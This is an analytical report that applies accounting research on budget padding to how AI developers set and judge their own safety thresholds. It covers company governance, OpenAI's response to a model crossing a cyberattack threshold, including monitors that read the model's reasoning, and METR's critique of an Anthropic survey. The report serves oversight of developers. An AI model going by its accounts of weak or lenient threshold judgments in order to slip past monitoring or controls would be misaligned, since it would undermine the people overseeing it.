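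The best-known contrary result came from Dunk's 1993 study of managers at manufacturing companies in the Sydney area. Dunk asked them how much say they had in the budget, how much weight their superiors gave it when judging them, and how much more they knew than their superiors. Slack was low when all three were high, and high when they were low. The existing literature had implied that slack would be greatest when all three were high, because such managers can influence the budget, benefit from an easier target and can hide the slack.

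One explanation is that managers reveal information when they help set their targets. Suppose the plant manager could meet a target of 100 but wants 85, and has to defend that figure in a meeting. The division head asks about a machine the manager bought last year, and her answer makes it clear that the plant could manage at least 95. They settle on 95. Participation let her ask for 15 units of slack, but the discussion reduced it to 5.

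*The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack* (Kren and Maiga, 2007) found evidence of this process. Managers who took part in budgeting revealed private information, which narrowed the gap between what they and their superiors knew, and a narrower gap was associated with less slack. Participation also had an offsetting effect. Whether it increases or reduces slack overall depends on which effect is stronger, which would explain why earlier researchers disagreed.

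Managers who pad their budgets may also risk losing their say in them. Lau and Eggleton (2003), in *The influence of information asymmetry and budget emphasis*, begin by observing that people respond well to participation when it is useful to them. A manager whose superior judges her by the budget has good reason to want a say in it. If he caught her padding, he might stop consulting her, and she would then have to meet whatever target he chose. This could help explain Dunk's result, at least for superiors who are attentive enough to catch padding and willing to act on it.

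Fair treatment may also limit slack. Wentzel (2004), in *Do Perceptions of Fairness Mitigate Managers' Use of Budgetary Slack*, points out that companies often can't eliminate managers' private information, because running some departments takes specialist knowledge that superiors lack. In her survey, managers who thought the budgeting process was fair had less slack in their efficiency targets.

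Surveys cover real managers and real budgets, but they can't establish causation, since superiors may give more say to managers they already trust not to pad. They also usually rely on managers' own accounts, and those who pad most may be least willing to admit it. Experiments can measure slack directly, but they leave out most of what happens in a budget meeting, including questions that might reveal what the manager knows. The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. The experiments show what people do when they can state a target without discussing it, and the surveys suggest that discussion with an informed superior can change the outcome.

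### Which findings are firm

Reviewers who covered the leading accounting and business-ethics journals up to January 2018 agreed that participation can either create or reduce slack. They found firmer evidence that people create less slack under truth-inducing pay schemes than under schemes that reward slack. Attitudes to risk also affect how much slack people create. Private information generally increases slack, but the size of the increase depends on factors such as participation and the superior's information systems. That fits Young's failure to find a simple effect.

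They also concluded that concerns about fairness and reputation reduce slack but that ethical concerns do not. This contradicts Stevens, who found ethics at least as strong a restraint as reputation. Many experimenters have reported that people often build in less slack than they could, and the disagreement doesn't overturn that finding. But it leaves open whether people hold back out of conscience, to look honest to themselves or others, or because they think some padding is fair. The reason matters for predictions, because concern for other people's opinion, unlike conscience, should restrain people less when nobody can see what they do.

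Social norms also reduced slack, so peers can influence how honestly people report. Batt, Cannon and Thornock (2019) found that managers feel more comfortable adjusting their reports to match their peers' when those peers face similar conditions. Both honest reporting and padding can therefore spread through a group.

The evidence base is narrow. Batt reviewed 59 empirical studies of budgeting in private companies, published between 2003 and 2023 in 19 well-regarded accounting journals. Nine were mainly about slack, and seven of those were experiments in the United States. Experiments with students were common in American research. Batt thinks researchers have learned more about how individuals behave than about how to reform the budgeting system as a whole. That is a serious gap for a comparison with AI developers, because it is organisations that set safety thresholds.

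### What carries over to a developer's thresholds

None of the experiments and surveys above involved AI developers or safety thresholds. The most obvious difference between the experiments and the developers' situation is the stakes. Stevens's students earned $11.83 on average for about two hours, and padding could add at most about 75 cents to a round's pay. A developer may gain or lose far more from the timing of a single release, and people who stay honest when padding is worth 75 cents might not when it is worth a fortune. On the other hand, a student loses very little by looking dishonest to an experimenter she may never meet again. Stevens argues that reputation and ethics probably restrain people more in real organisations, where a bad name can end a career. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

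Output was also easy to measure. A student who had made 15 units in the last round could forecast the next one well, and Church and colleagues gave their managers the exact cost. A developer testing for dangerous abilities often has no comparable figure. Measurement also seems to affect honesty. Batt reports that in an experiment by Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018), students reported more honestly when an information system gave more precise readings, but the benefit was smaller when the system was less accurate. If the same is true of developers, better tests would reduce both padding and error.

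In most of the experiments, one person set one target for one superior. A developer's threshold passes through researchers, lawyers, safety staff and executives, who may disagree about what the company should promise. A student who felt that padding was wrong could set a higher budget, but a safety researcher who feels the same way may have to persuade an executive who doesn't. The accountants in the 2006 experiment often gave way to that kind of pressure.

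These findings support some tentative predictions. Developers with a reason to pad their thresholds would vary widely in how much they pad, and some would hardly pad at all. They would pad more where outsiders can see less, so they would pad the tests more than the published trigger. The evidence for this second prediction comes mainly from comparing students whose manager saw their budgets with students whose manager saw nothing, so it is stronger for hiding everything than for small differences in disclosure.

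Sharing the gain could make padding easier to justify. Many people at a developer may benefit from an earlier release, through their pay, their shares or the success of a product they have worked on, so someone who sets a lenient threshold can think of it as helping coworkers. The second experiment by Church and colleagues suggests that coworkers could counter this by making it known that they would rather have an honest threshold than the benefit of a lenient one. A developer's staff may want honest thresholds more than its managers assume. But the managers in that experiment could act on such a message on their own and without giving up much, and an executive who has to consider investors and competitors may find it harder.

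Risk aversion had a clear effect in Young's experiment, but it could make an AI developer's safety threshold either more lenient or more strict. A cautious plant manager pads her budget because she worries about missing it. Cautious executives at an AI developer will set a lenient threshold if they worry most about having to delay a product, and a strict one if they worry most about their own model causing a catastrophe.

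Dunk's result doesn't apply directly to AI developers either. A developer has both a large say in its thresholds and much private information, and the Sydney managers in that position had little slack when their superiors also gave weight to the budget. But if this happened because managers revealed what they knew during budgeting, the result depends on having a superior who asks questions and can use the answers. A developer that discusses its draft thresholds in detail with well-informed outsiders might have less slack for the same reason. A developer that writes them alone would keep both its say and its private information, which is closer to the situation of the students whose manager saw nothing.

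The budgeting research suggests looking at how freely the people who set a safety threshold can be contradicted by others who know as much as they do. It can't be used to estimate how much slack the threshold contains. Stevens's 41 percent is how far accounting students understated their skill at turning numbers into letters under one pay rule, and it can't be converted into points on a test of biological knowledge.

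## Who writes and judges the thresholds, and what only they know

The argument for expecting padding assumes that AI developers write their own thresholds, gain from lenient ones, and know more than the people who check them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do write their own thresholds. But inside a company, the people who test a model may not be the ones who decide what to do about the results, and the two groups may want different things.

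### Who decides at each company

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's own experts assess its models and draft the risk reports. They ask colleagues for criticism and usually consult some outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do with the model. The same two people propose changes to the thresholds, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board and the trust normally hear about a decision on a model only after it is made. Their approval is necessary only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

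At OpenAI, a committee does more of the judging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from across the company. The group approves the analysis of each danger, including the thresholds, and decides from the test results whether a model has crossed one. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The chief executive or a delegate receives its recommendations and makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without hearing from them, although the board can reverse the decision.

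That framework dates from April 2025. In a May 2026 post about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind reveals much less about who does what. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. The company doesn't name the members of either, and the framework's section on governance is a single paragraph. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but finds that section thin.

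| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company staff, with the Safety Advisory Group's approval | Not stated |
| Tests the models | Company experts | Company staff, plus outsiders if OpenAI sees a need | Company staff, plus outside experts "as needed" |
| Judges whether a model has crossed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
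| Decides whether to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Approves changes | Board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | Unnamed "governance bodies" review them |

None of the three companies needs outside permission to set a threshold or to decide that a model is below it. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public risk report leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so it could also avoid the review by interpreting the threshold leniently, unless the trust asked for one.

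Google DeepMind also controls its own safety margin. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches the main ones. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the main one, the company may move the alert threshold. It may also adjust the alert threshold if AI is improving so fast that the margin has become too small. Both rules are sensible, since an alert that goes off much too early is of little use, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgment of how far away the main threshold is.

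### Different people, different interests

A plant manager knows what her plant can make, proposes the target and collects the bonus for meeting it. At an AI developer, different people have these roles. The experts who test a model know most about it, while the chief executive answers for the company's revenue. Someone who took a safety job to help prevent a catastrophe may prefer a strict threshold. If so, the subordinate, who has the information, wants a demanding target and the superior would prefer an easy one, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in budgeting.

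Executives who receive an honest estimate from their experts could then add slack by overruling it or by picking the most lenient of several estimates. OpenAI's chief executive has the formal power to do either, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used it to add slack. Experts may also soften an estimate before they give it to executives, as many accountants in the 2006 experiment did under pressure from superiors.

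People's interests don't depend only on their jobs, though. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He argues that safety-minded staff often do much of the work such policies create, which can keep them from more important work. A safety researcher could therefore want a lighter requirement for the sake of safety, while an executive could want a stricter one because a disaster might ruin the company.

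The people who write the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results all work for the same company, though not all on the same teams. The final decision belongs to people who have to weigh safety against the business.

Staff who disagree with a verdict need to see the evidence to restrain the people who write and judge the thresholds. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases and interprets the policy, receives these breach reports, but staff can choose a different recipient. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company may withhold very sensitive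 information.

### What a crossing costs

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. One way to reach that threshold is to find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

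OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It moved testing into isolated environments and set up automated monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever it acted on its own, including during training. The monitoring used about 20 percent extra computing power, according to Constantin. OpenAI told reporters it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

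OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools and gave no date for a general release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that its safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Long tasks might then stop partway for customers who had built Astra into their own software. Crossing the threshold therefore took time and computing power from OpenAI, and probably lost it some customers' goodwill.

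The Astra case is evidence against the idea that developers reliably build slack into their thresholds. OpenAI accepted much of this burden while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. A developer looking for an excuse to wait could have asked for more tests. But other pressures may have contributed. The announcement followed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach, but a lenient verdict would still have been harder to defend than usual. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is.

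OpenAI also had some freedom to decide how much crossing the threshold would disrupt its work. Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. The company paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. This was consistent with the framework if those controls were strong enough, and it was up to OpenAI to judge whether they were.

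Google DeepMind openly takes cost into account when it recommends safeguards. For a model that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities, it recommends exceptional security despite "substantial innovation costs", but only as something the whole industry must adopt. For a model that speeds up AI research a great deal but falls short of that, it recommends a lower level, partly because a thief would gain less from the weights alone, which makes expensive protection harder to justify. Weighing costs this way doesn't create slack if the company believes the lower level is adequate, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the company chose that level because it was adequate or because it was affordable.

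### Pressure inside Anthropic

Anthropic's older policy could have made a crossing far more disruptive than Astra's. As staff understood it, the policy would have required the company to protect its models' weights from state-backed attackers once a model reached either of two high thresholds, one for chemical and biological weapons and the other for AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach those thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same.

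In February 2026 he described how this had affected the people assessing the models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure had not been there.

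Karnofsky advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he was close to the decisions, and a company gains nothing when an employee says its risk assessments were under pressure. He did have a reason to stress the pressure, because he was defending a new policy that dropped the commitments he blamed for it. His account is still good evidence that Anthropic stood to gain from lenient verdicts and that its staff felt the pressure. His assurance about the verdicts themselves is weaker evidence, because he had helped the company reach them.

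The assurance is also compatible with a modest bias. Suppose the evidence about each of five models could support either verdict. Staff under pressure could choose the lenient verdict all five times without making an unreasonable call, whereas staff under no pressure would probably split their verdicts. An outsider who examined each decision separately might find nothing wrong.

The pressure Karnofsky describes differs from a plant manager's wish for a bonus. Someone who believes a strict verdict would cripple a relatively careful company while its rivals carried on can choose the lenient one with a clear conscience. In the experiments by Church and colleagues, managers may have found padding easier to excuse when a coworker also gained from it. Being able to tell oneself that the whole world gains may be an even stronger excuse.

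Anthropic's current policy contains no commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals do, so crossing a threshold now has less serious consequences for the company. Karnofsky expects this to make honest reporting easier, which is part of his wider argument that companies should set goals they can achieve. Anthropic would still have to delay development or release as needed to contain the risk if its model had crossed the threshold for AI research and the company were clearly ahead of its competitors.

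### How Anthropic ruled out automated research

Pressure can most easily influence a verdict that depends on people's opinions. By early 2026, Anthropic was relying on such opinions to judge another of its thresholds, which a model crossed if it could fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. AI with that ability could speed up its own development faster than people could deal with the risks. In February, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. But it acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

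Anthropic's technical report, quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026), said the model did so well on most of the company's automated tests that they were no longer useful. The report's estimates of how much the model increased productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Differences between jobs may explain some of that range, but it suggests that people had trouble agreeing on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its verdict.

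Anthropic had less reason to be lenient at this threshold than at the two higher ones. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. But it had already promised to publish a report on that risk for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after launching the model.

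In March and April 2026, METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and answered other questions in writing, so METR could check details that readers of the risk report could not.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

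Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages to ask what they had meant. It reported that some had an easier or different threshold in mind, and others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and one hadn't answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

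METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, and employees read in its opening line that their answers would help rule those safeguards in or out. A heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee could easily guess which answer the company expected.

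METR doubted that employees could estimate such chances well. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgments about AI's effects on their work. It was especially doubtful that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do at its best. Sixteen people is also a small group, so even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all had answered no, about one in six of its researchers could plausibly have disagreed.

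A more basic objection was that the survey asked about full automation. AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people decided only the direction of the research. The model would not have replaced every researcher, but progress might still speed up enough to create the danger the threshold was meant to detect.

### How a survey can create slack without intent

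METR found no sign that Anthropic had sought a reassuring answer. It saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, but nothing it learned suggested that the messages had put strong pressure on the five employees. Still, several features of the survey could have made the model look less capable than the employees believed it was.

The answer options could have hidden serious doubts. Suppose all 16 employees privately thought the model had a 40 percent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) All of them would have answered "unlikely", and the company could have reported a unanimous result. But a 40 percent chance of crossing a threshold doesn't justify calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning less than 1 percent, or letting people write in a percentage.

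Questioning only the employees who gave worrying answers could have distorted the result even if every conversation was fair. Suppose 12 of the 16 employees think the model falls short and four think it could do the job. Four people in each group misread the question and give the opposite of the answer they mean. The survey still shows the correct totals, 12 reassuring answers and four worrying ones. The company then contacts only the four who gave worrying answers, and they correct their mistake. All 16 answers are now reassuring, although four employees still believe the model has crossed the threshold.

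METR called the follow-ups a minor issue, but noted that people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. In budgeting experiments, by contrast, people padded their budgets less when a superior could see their choice, but that superior wanted an honest budget. Being seen may push people towards whatever answer they think the observer wants, and someone who contacts only the employees with worrying answers seems to want reassuring ones.

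A small difference in wording also made the result look stronger than it was. The survey asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to the software around it, but the risk report left out the word "modest". Someone who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have been less doubtful about large ones. METR expected Anthropic to add the word.

All these features make the model look safer, and errors that mostly point in one direction are a possible sign of padding. The sign is weak here because METR was checking whether a reassuring claim had enough support, so it would have looked for weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic was also fairly open about the survey. It had disclosed the five original answers in its technical report on the model, and gave METR the questions that revealed most of the other problems.

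A test's shortfall counts as slack only if the developer knows about it. There is no evidence that Anthropic knew in February that its survey was likely to understate the model's abilities, so the faults look like errors. Once METR had explained the faults, Anthropic knew about them. If it used the same survey again without fixing it, any resulting gap would be slack, even if nobody had meant to create it.

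### When outsiders have better evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Anthropic privately supplied more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. This made a low risk more plausible, but METR found it insufficient too.

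Evidence from outside the company persuaded METR. It had run its own tests of how long a programming task Opus 4.6 could complete. The public had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. If the model could have done an entry-level researcher's job with a few modest improvements, some of its many users would probably have noticed.

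This complicates the claim that developers know more than the people who check them. Anthropic had 16 opinions, and outsiders eventually had better evidence about what the model could do than the risk report contained. Anthropic's advantage was knowing how it had reached its verdict. Without its cooperation, METR could not have learned that the lowest answer covered everything up to 50 percent, or that one employee had never answered directly. Those details matter because a developer that reaches the right conclusion by a weak method may reach the wrong one next time.

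Most of the outside evidence also came too late to affect the release. METR began its review in March, a month after Anthropic had announced its verdict, and the lack of alarming reports was informative only because people had been using the model for months. Outsiders know least about a model when the company is deciding whether to release it, because they have usually had little or no access to it by then.

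Outsiders know even less about a model that a company uses only internally. METR's conclusion covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including automated research, than the models it has already analysed. But Anthropic itself makes that determination. Google DeepMind may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own research to judge whether a model has reached the company's research thresholds. That may be the best evidence available, since few other organisations put as much effort into AI research, but outsiders can't collect it.

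## The trade-off between commitment and padding

A regulator or an independent panel could set the thresholds instead of the developer. It would have no product to release, and so less reason to be lenient. But the developer's staff would still have to build the safeguards, and people may put less effort into meeting a target that someone else has chosen. A strict target that a developer neglects could protect the public less than an easier one that it meets.

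### Whether having a say makes people try harder

In the 1980s, psychologists disagreed about whether people work harder for goals they have helped to set. Gary Latham argued that helping to set a goal made no substantial difference to commitment or performance. Miriam Erez argued that people performed better when they had discussed a goal as a group and accepted it. Both had experimental evidence. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how the two reviewed each other's studies and designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

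In work published in 1988, the three traced much of the disagreement to how experimenters had assigned the goals. Erez's experimenters had only told people what to achieve, while Latham's had also explained why. When experimenters gave a reason, people did about as well with an assigned goal as with one they had helped to set.

This weakens the case for letting developers choose their own thresholds, because a regulator that explained its thresholds well might get the same commitment from them. But the people in these experiments only had to work harder at a short task. A safety threshold can cost a company months of sales, and a good explanation may not make up for that.

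### Asking for advice and ignoring it

A regulator could also consult developers but keep the final decision. That may backfire if the developers feel that their advice doesn't count. Krishnan, Marinich and Shields (2013), in *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication*, studied this problem with 82 MBA students who played managers. As in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the students asked a superior for money to cover a production cost that only they knew, here between $2 and $8, and kept whatever was left over. The students didn't know that the superior was a set of fixed rules.

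Some students received the budget they requested. Others had each request cut by a random amount between $0.80 and $1.20. The rest received $5 regardless of their request. If the budget didn't cover the cost, production stopped and the student earned only a salary.

Krishnan and colleagues measured honesty as the share of the possible padding that a student left unclaimed. After seeing how their superior responded, students who got what they asked for averaged 76 percent, and everyone else averaged 58 percent. In the last two of the five periods, honesty averaged 63 percent among students who always received $5 and 46 percent among those whose requests were cut, a difference just short of statistical significance.

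| How the superior treated requests | Honesty in periods 4 and 5 | Company's average profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Granted them in full | Not reported separately | $2.21 |
| Cut them by about $1 | 46% | $1.05 |
| Ignored them and paid $5 | 63% | $1.49 |

The profits cover periods 2 to 5 and are based on an assumed selling price of $8. At that price, the company earned the most by trusting its managers, even though many of them padded.

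Krishnan and colleagues think the students expected their requests to influence their budgets and retaliated when they didn't. Afterwards, the students rated how well the superior had kept promises, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who got what they asked for gave an average of 6.1, while the other two groups gave 3.6 and 3.4. Greed doesn't easily explain why students who always received $5 exaggerated their costs, since a higher request couldn't get them a higher budget.

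Students whose requests were cut had a more ordinary reason than resentment to exaggerate. If production cost $5 and a student expected about $1 to be cut, she had to ask for about $6 to keep the plant running. That request would lower her honesty score to 67 percent, although she would keep almost nothing. Some of the exaggeration that looks like resentment may therefore have been an attempt to cover costs.

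The effect persisted after five periods, when each student got a new superior who followed a different rule. Students who now received everything they asked for scored 63 percent if an earlier superior had cut or ignored their requests, compared with 76 percent for students who had started under the generous rule. The first group also trusted the new superior much less.

A regulator that always tightened developers' proposals by a fixed amount might likewise teach them to propose looser thresholds. Safety staff inside a company may also start to exaggerate their warnings if they expect executives to discount them, and executives who notice the exaggeration will discount the warnings further.

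### Why companies accept easy targets

Companies often settle for budgets that their managers are very likely to meet. In *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers* (1989), Merchant and Manzoni studied 54 divisions of 12 corporations and found that managers could expect to meet most of their annual targets eight or nine years out of ten. Most accounting textbooks recommended targets that people would meet less than half the time, on the theory that such targets motivate people best.

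The managers said their targets were still challenging, and they thought achievable targets improved the company's reporting, planning and control over the business. A company that hires staff or borrows money based on a budget has good reason to want a reliable figure. Managers who benefit from easy targets may overstate the advantages, but the textbooks had ignored the value of commitments that managers keep.

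Easy targets usually contain slack. A division that beats an easy profit target still keeps the extra profit, but a developer that meets an easy safeguard target may be no safer if attackers can still get through.

### When an easier target protects more

A simple calculation shows how much padding commitment can make up for. Suppose a regulator sets a safeguard target of 100 on some scale of strength, and there is a 0.4 probability that the developer will honour it. Left to itself, the developer would set a target of 70 and honour it with a probability of 0.8. (All the numbers are invented.) If a target that the developer doesn't honour gives no protection, the average protection is:

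imposed target: 100 × 0.4 = 40

self-set target: 70 × 0.8 = 56

The developer's own target gives more protection on average, although it is 30 points easier. The developer could pad it further and still do better than the regulator, as long as the target stayed above the break-even point:

break-even target = 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

If the developer sets its target below 50, the regulator's target protects the public better. The regulator's target would also give more protection than a self-set target of 70 if the regulator used inspections, fines or a convincing explanation to raise the likelihood of compliance from 0.4 to above 0.56.

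The model overstates the benefit of self-setting if the developer meets its own target mainly because that target is easier. A regulator could then impose a target of 70 and get much the same compliance, without the risk of further padding by the developer. The calculation also counts a missed target as worthless, although a developer that aims for 100 might reach 60. And it depends on someone being able to tell whether the developer has met its target, which is difficult if the developer judges its own compliance.

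The most serious omission is that protection may not rise in proportion to a safeguard's strength. A safeguard below some critical level may protect no one, just as a lock that takes five minutes to pick is no use against a burglar who has ten. The table shows the chance that the safeguards hold for different levels of strength needed to stop an attacker.

| Strength needed to stop an attacker | Imposed target of 100 | Self-set target of 70 |
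|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 80% |
| 80 | 40% | 0% |

If attackers can defeat anything weaker than 80, a developer that faithfully meets its own target of 70 protects nobody, while the regulator's target has a 40 percent chance of working. Averages can therefore make a self-set target look better than it is, and correcting for this requires some idea of the critical level.

### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

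Holden Karnofsky used a similar argument to justify the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He had hoped that safety frameworks would act as forcing functions, public goals that push a company to do work it would otherwise put off. His experience at Anthropic convinced him that such goals work best when they are "ambitious but achievable".

His main success story is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. Anthropic's old policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed filters for this purpose, but the work also required many other people. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who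 should be exempt, and worked with the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms.

These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks they worked together because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very like its policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. Anthropic also counts the filters as a success, and says it put all the safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

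The filters were off on the contractor platforms until April 2026, so the success was less complete than it seemed. A goal can get people to build a safeguard, but they may still not notice where it is missing.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Some Anthropic employees thought they had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the models' weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed an easier goal, which he thinks the company would probably have met without some of its most demanding work, such as limiting how fast data can leave its network to make files as large as a model's weights hard to steal. He worries that Anthropic concentrated on a few such projects and neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

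Karnofsky thought the company could not protect later models against state-backed attackers without a long pause, so that goal gave people little to work towards. They could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline came late. He compares the company to a runner, who will run faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record.

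Karnofsky also thinks that if a rule is so demanding that the people carrying it out find it unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because policies that burden companies heavily for little benefit could turn people against safety work in general.

Budgeting research highlights a weakness in Karnofsky's argument. The company knows better than anyone what it can achieve, and it has a reason to underestimate it. He says only that strong jailbreak protection "turned out" to be achievable, and a more pessimistic company might have ruled it out in advance.

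Outside evidence supports him on the highest level of security. The research organisation RAND, which grades protection for model weights from SL1 to SL5, says SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But according to GovAI, Anthropic moved SL4 from its own obligations to its recommendations for the industry. RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was unachievable.

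When a company chooses goals because they are achievable, it also stops basing them on the level of danger. Karnofsky says that Anthropic had derived its old goals from a view of which protections would keep the risk low, and that the new approach is incompatible with this. A company that sets goals by what it can do may meet them all and still be unsafe. Such goals may not be padded, since the company may be aiming as high as it can, but the public could be just as exposed as if they were.

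### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

In version 3 of its policy, released on February 24, 2026, Anthropic required itself to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, protection against misuse, model behaviour, and government policy. The company calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic (2026) says in the Roadmap that the goals may change, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read an unredacted version. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to give staff enough reason to meet the goals. He acknowledges that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training new models, but thinks more specific and realistic goals will make up for it.

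On April 2, just over five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals. It had begun two "moonshot" security projects, which explore ambitious ideas that may not work. It had also finished an internal report on how long to keep customers' conversations. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of them, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the Roadmap's old entries, records how these and later goals turned out.

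| Goal | Anthropic's stated confidence | Due in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three moonshot projects | High | April 2026 | Began two |
| Write a report on data retention | High | April 2026 | Finished in March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | None stated | July 2026 | Declared met in July |
| List what a highly secure research environment would need | None stated | May 2026, later September | Declared broadly met |
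| Build a prototype to check which model produced an output | None stated | September 2026 | Declared met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | Moderate to high | October 2026 | Retired, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers | Moderate | January 2027 | Declared met in October 2026 |

### Easy goals or good execution

The two quick successes provide little evidence of whether Anthropic can meet difficult goals. One required the company to choose and start some projects, and the other to write a report. Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" of doing both. Neither made a model safer by itself, though both could lead to work that did.

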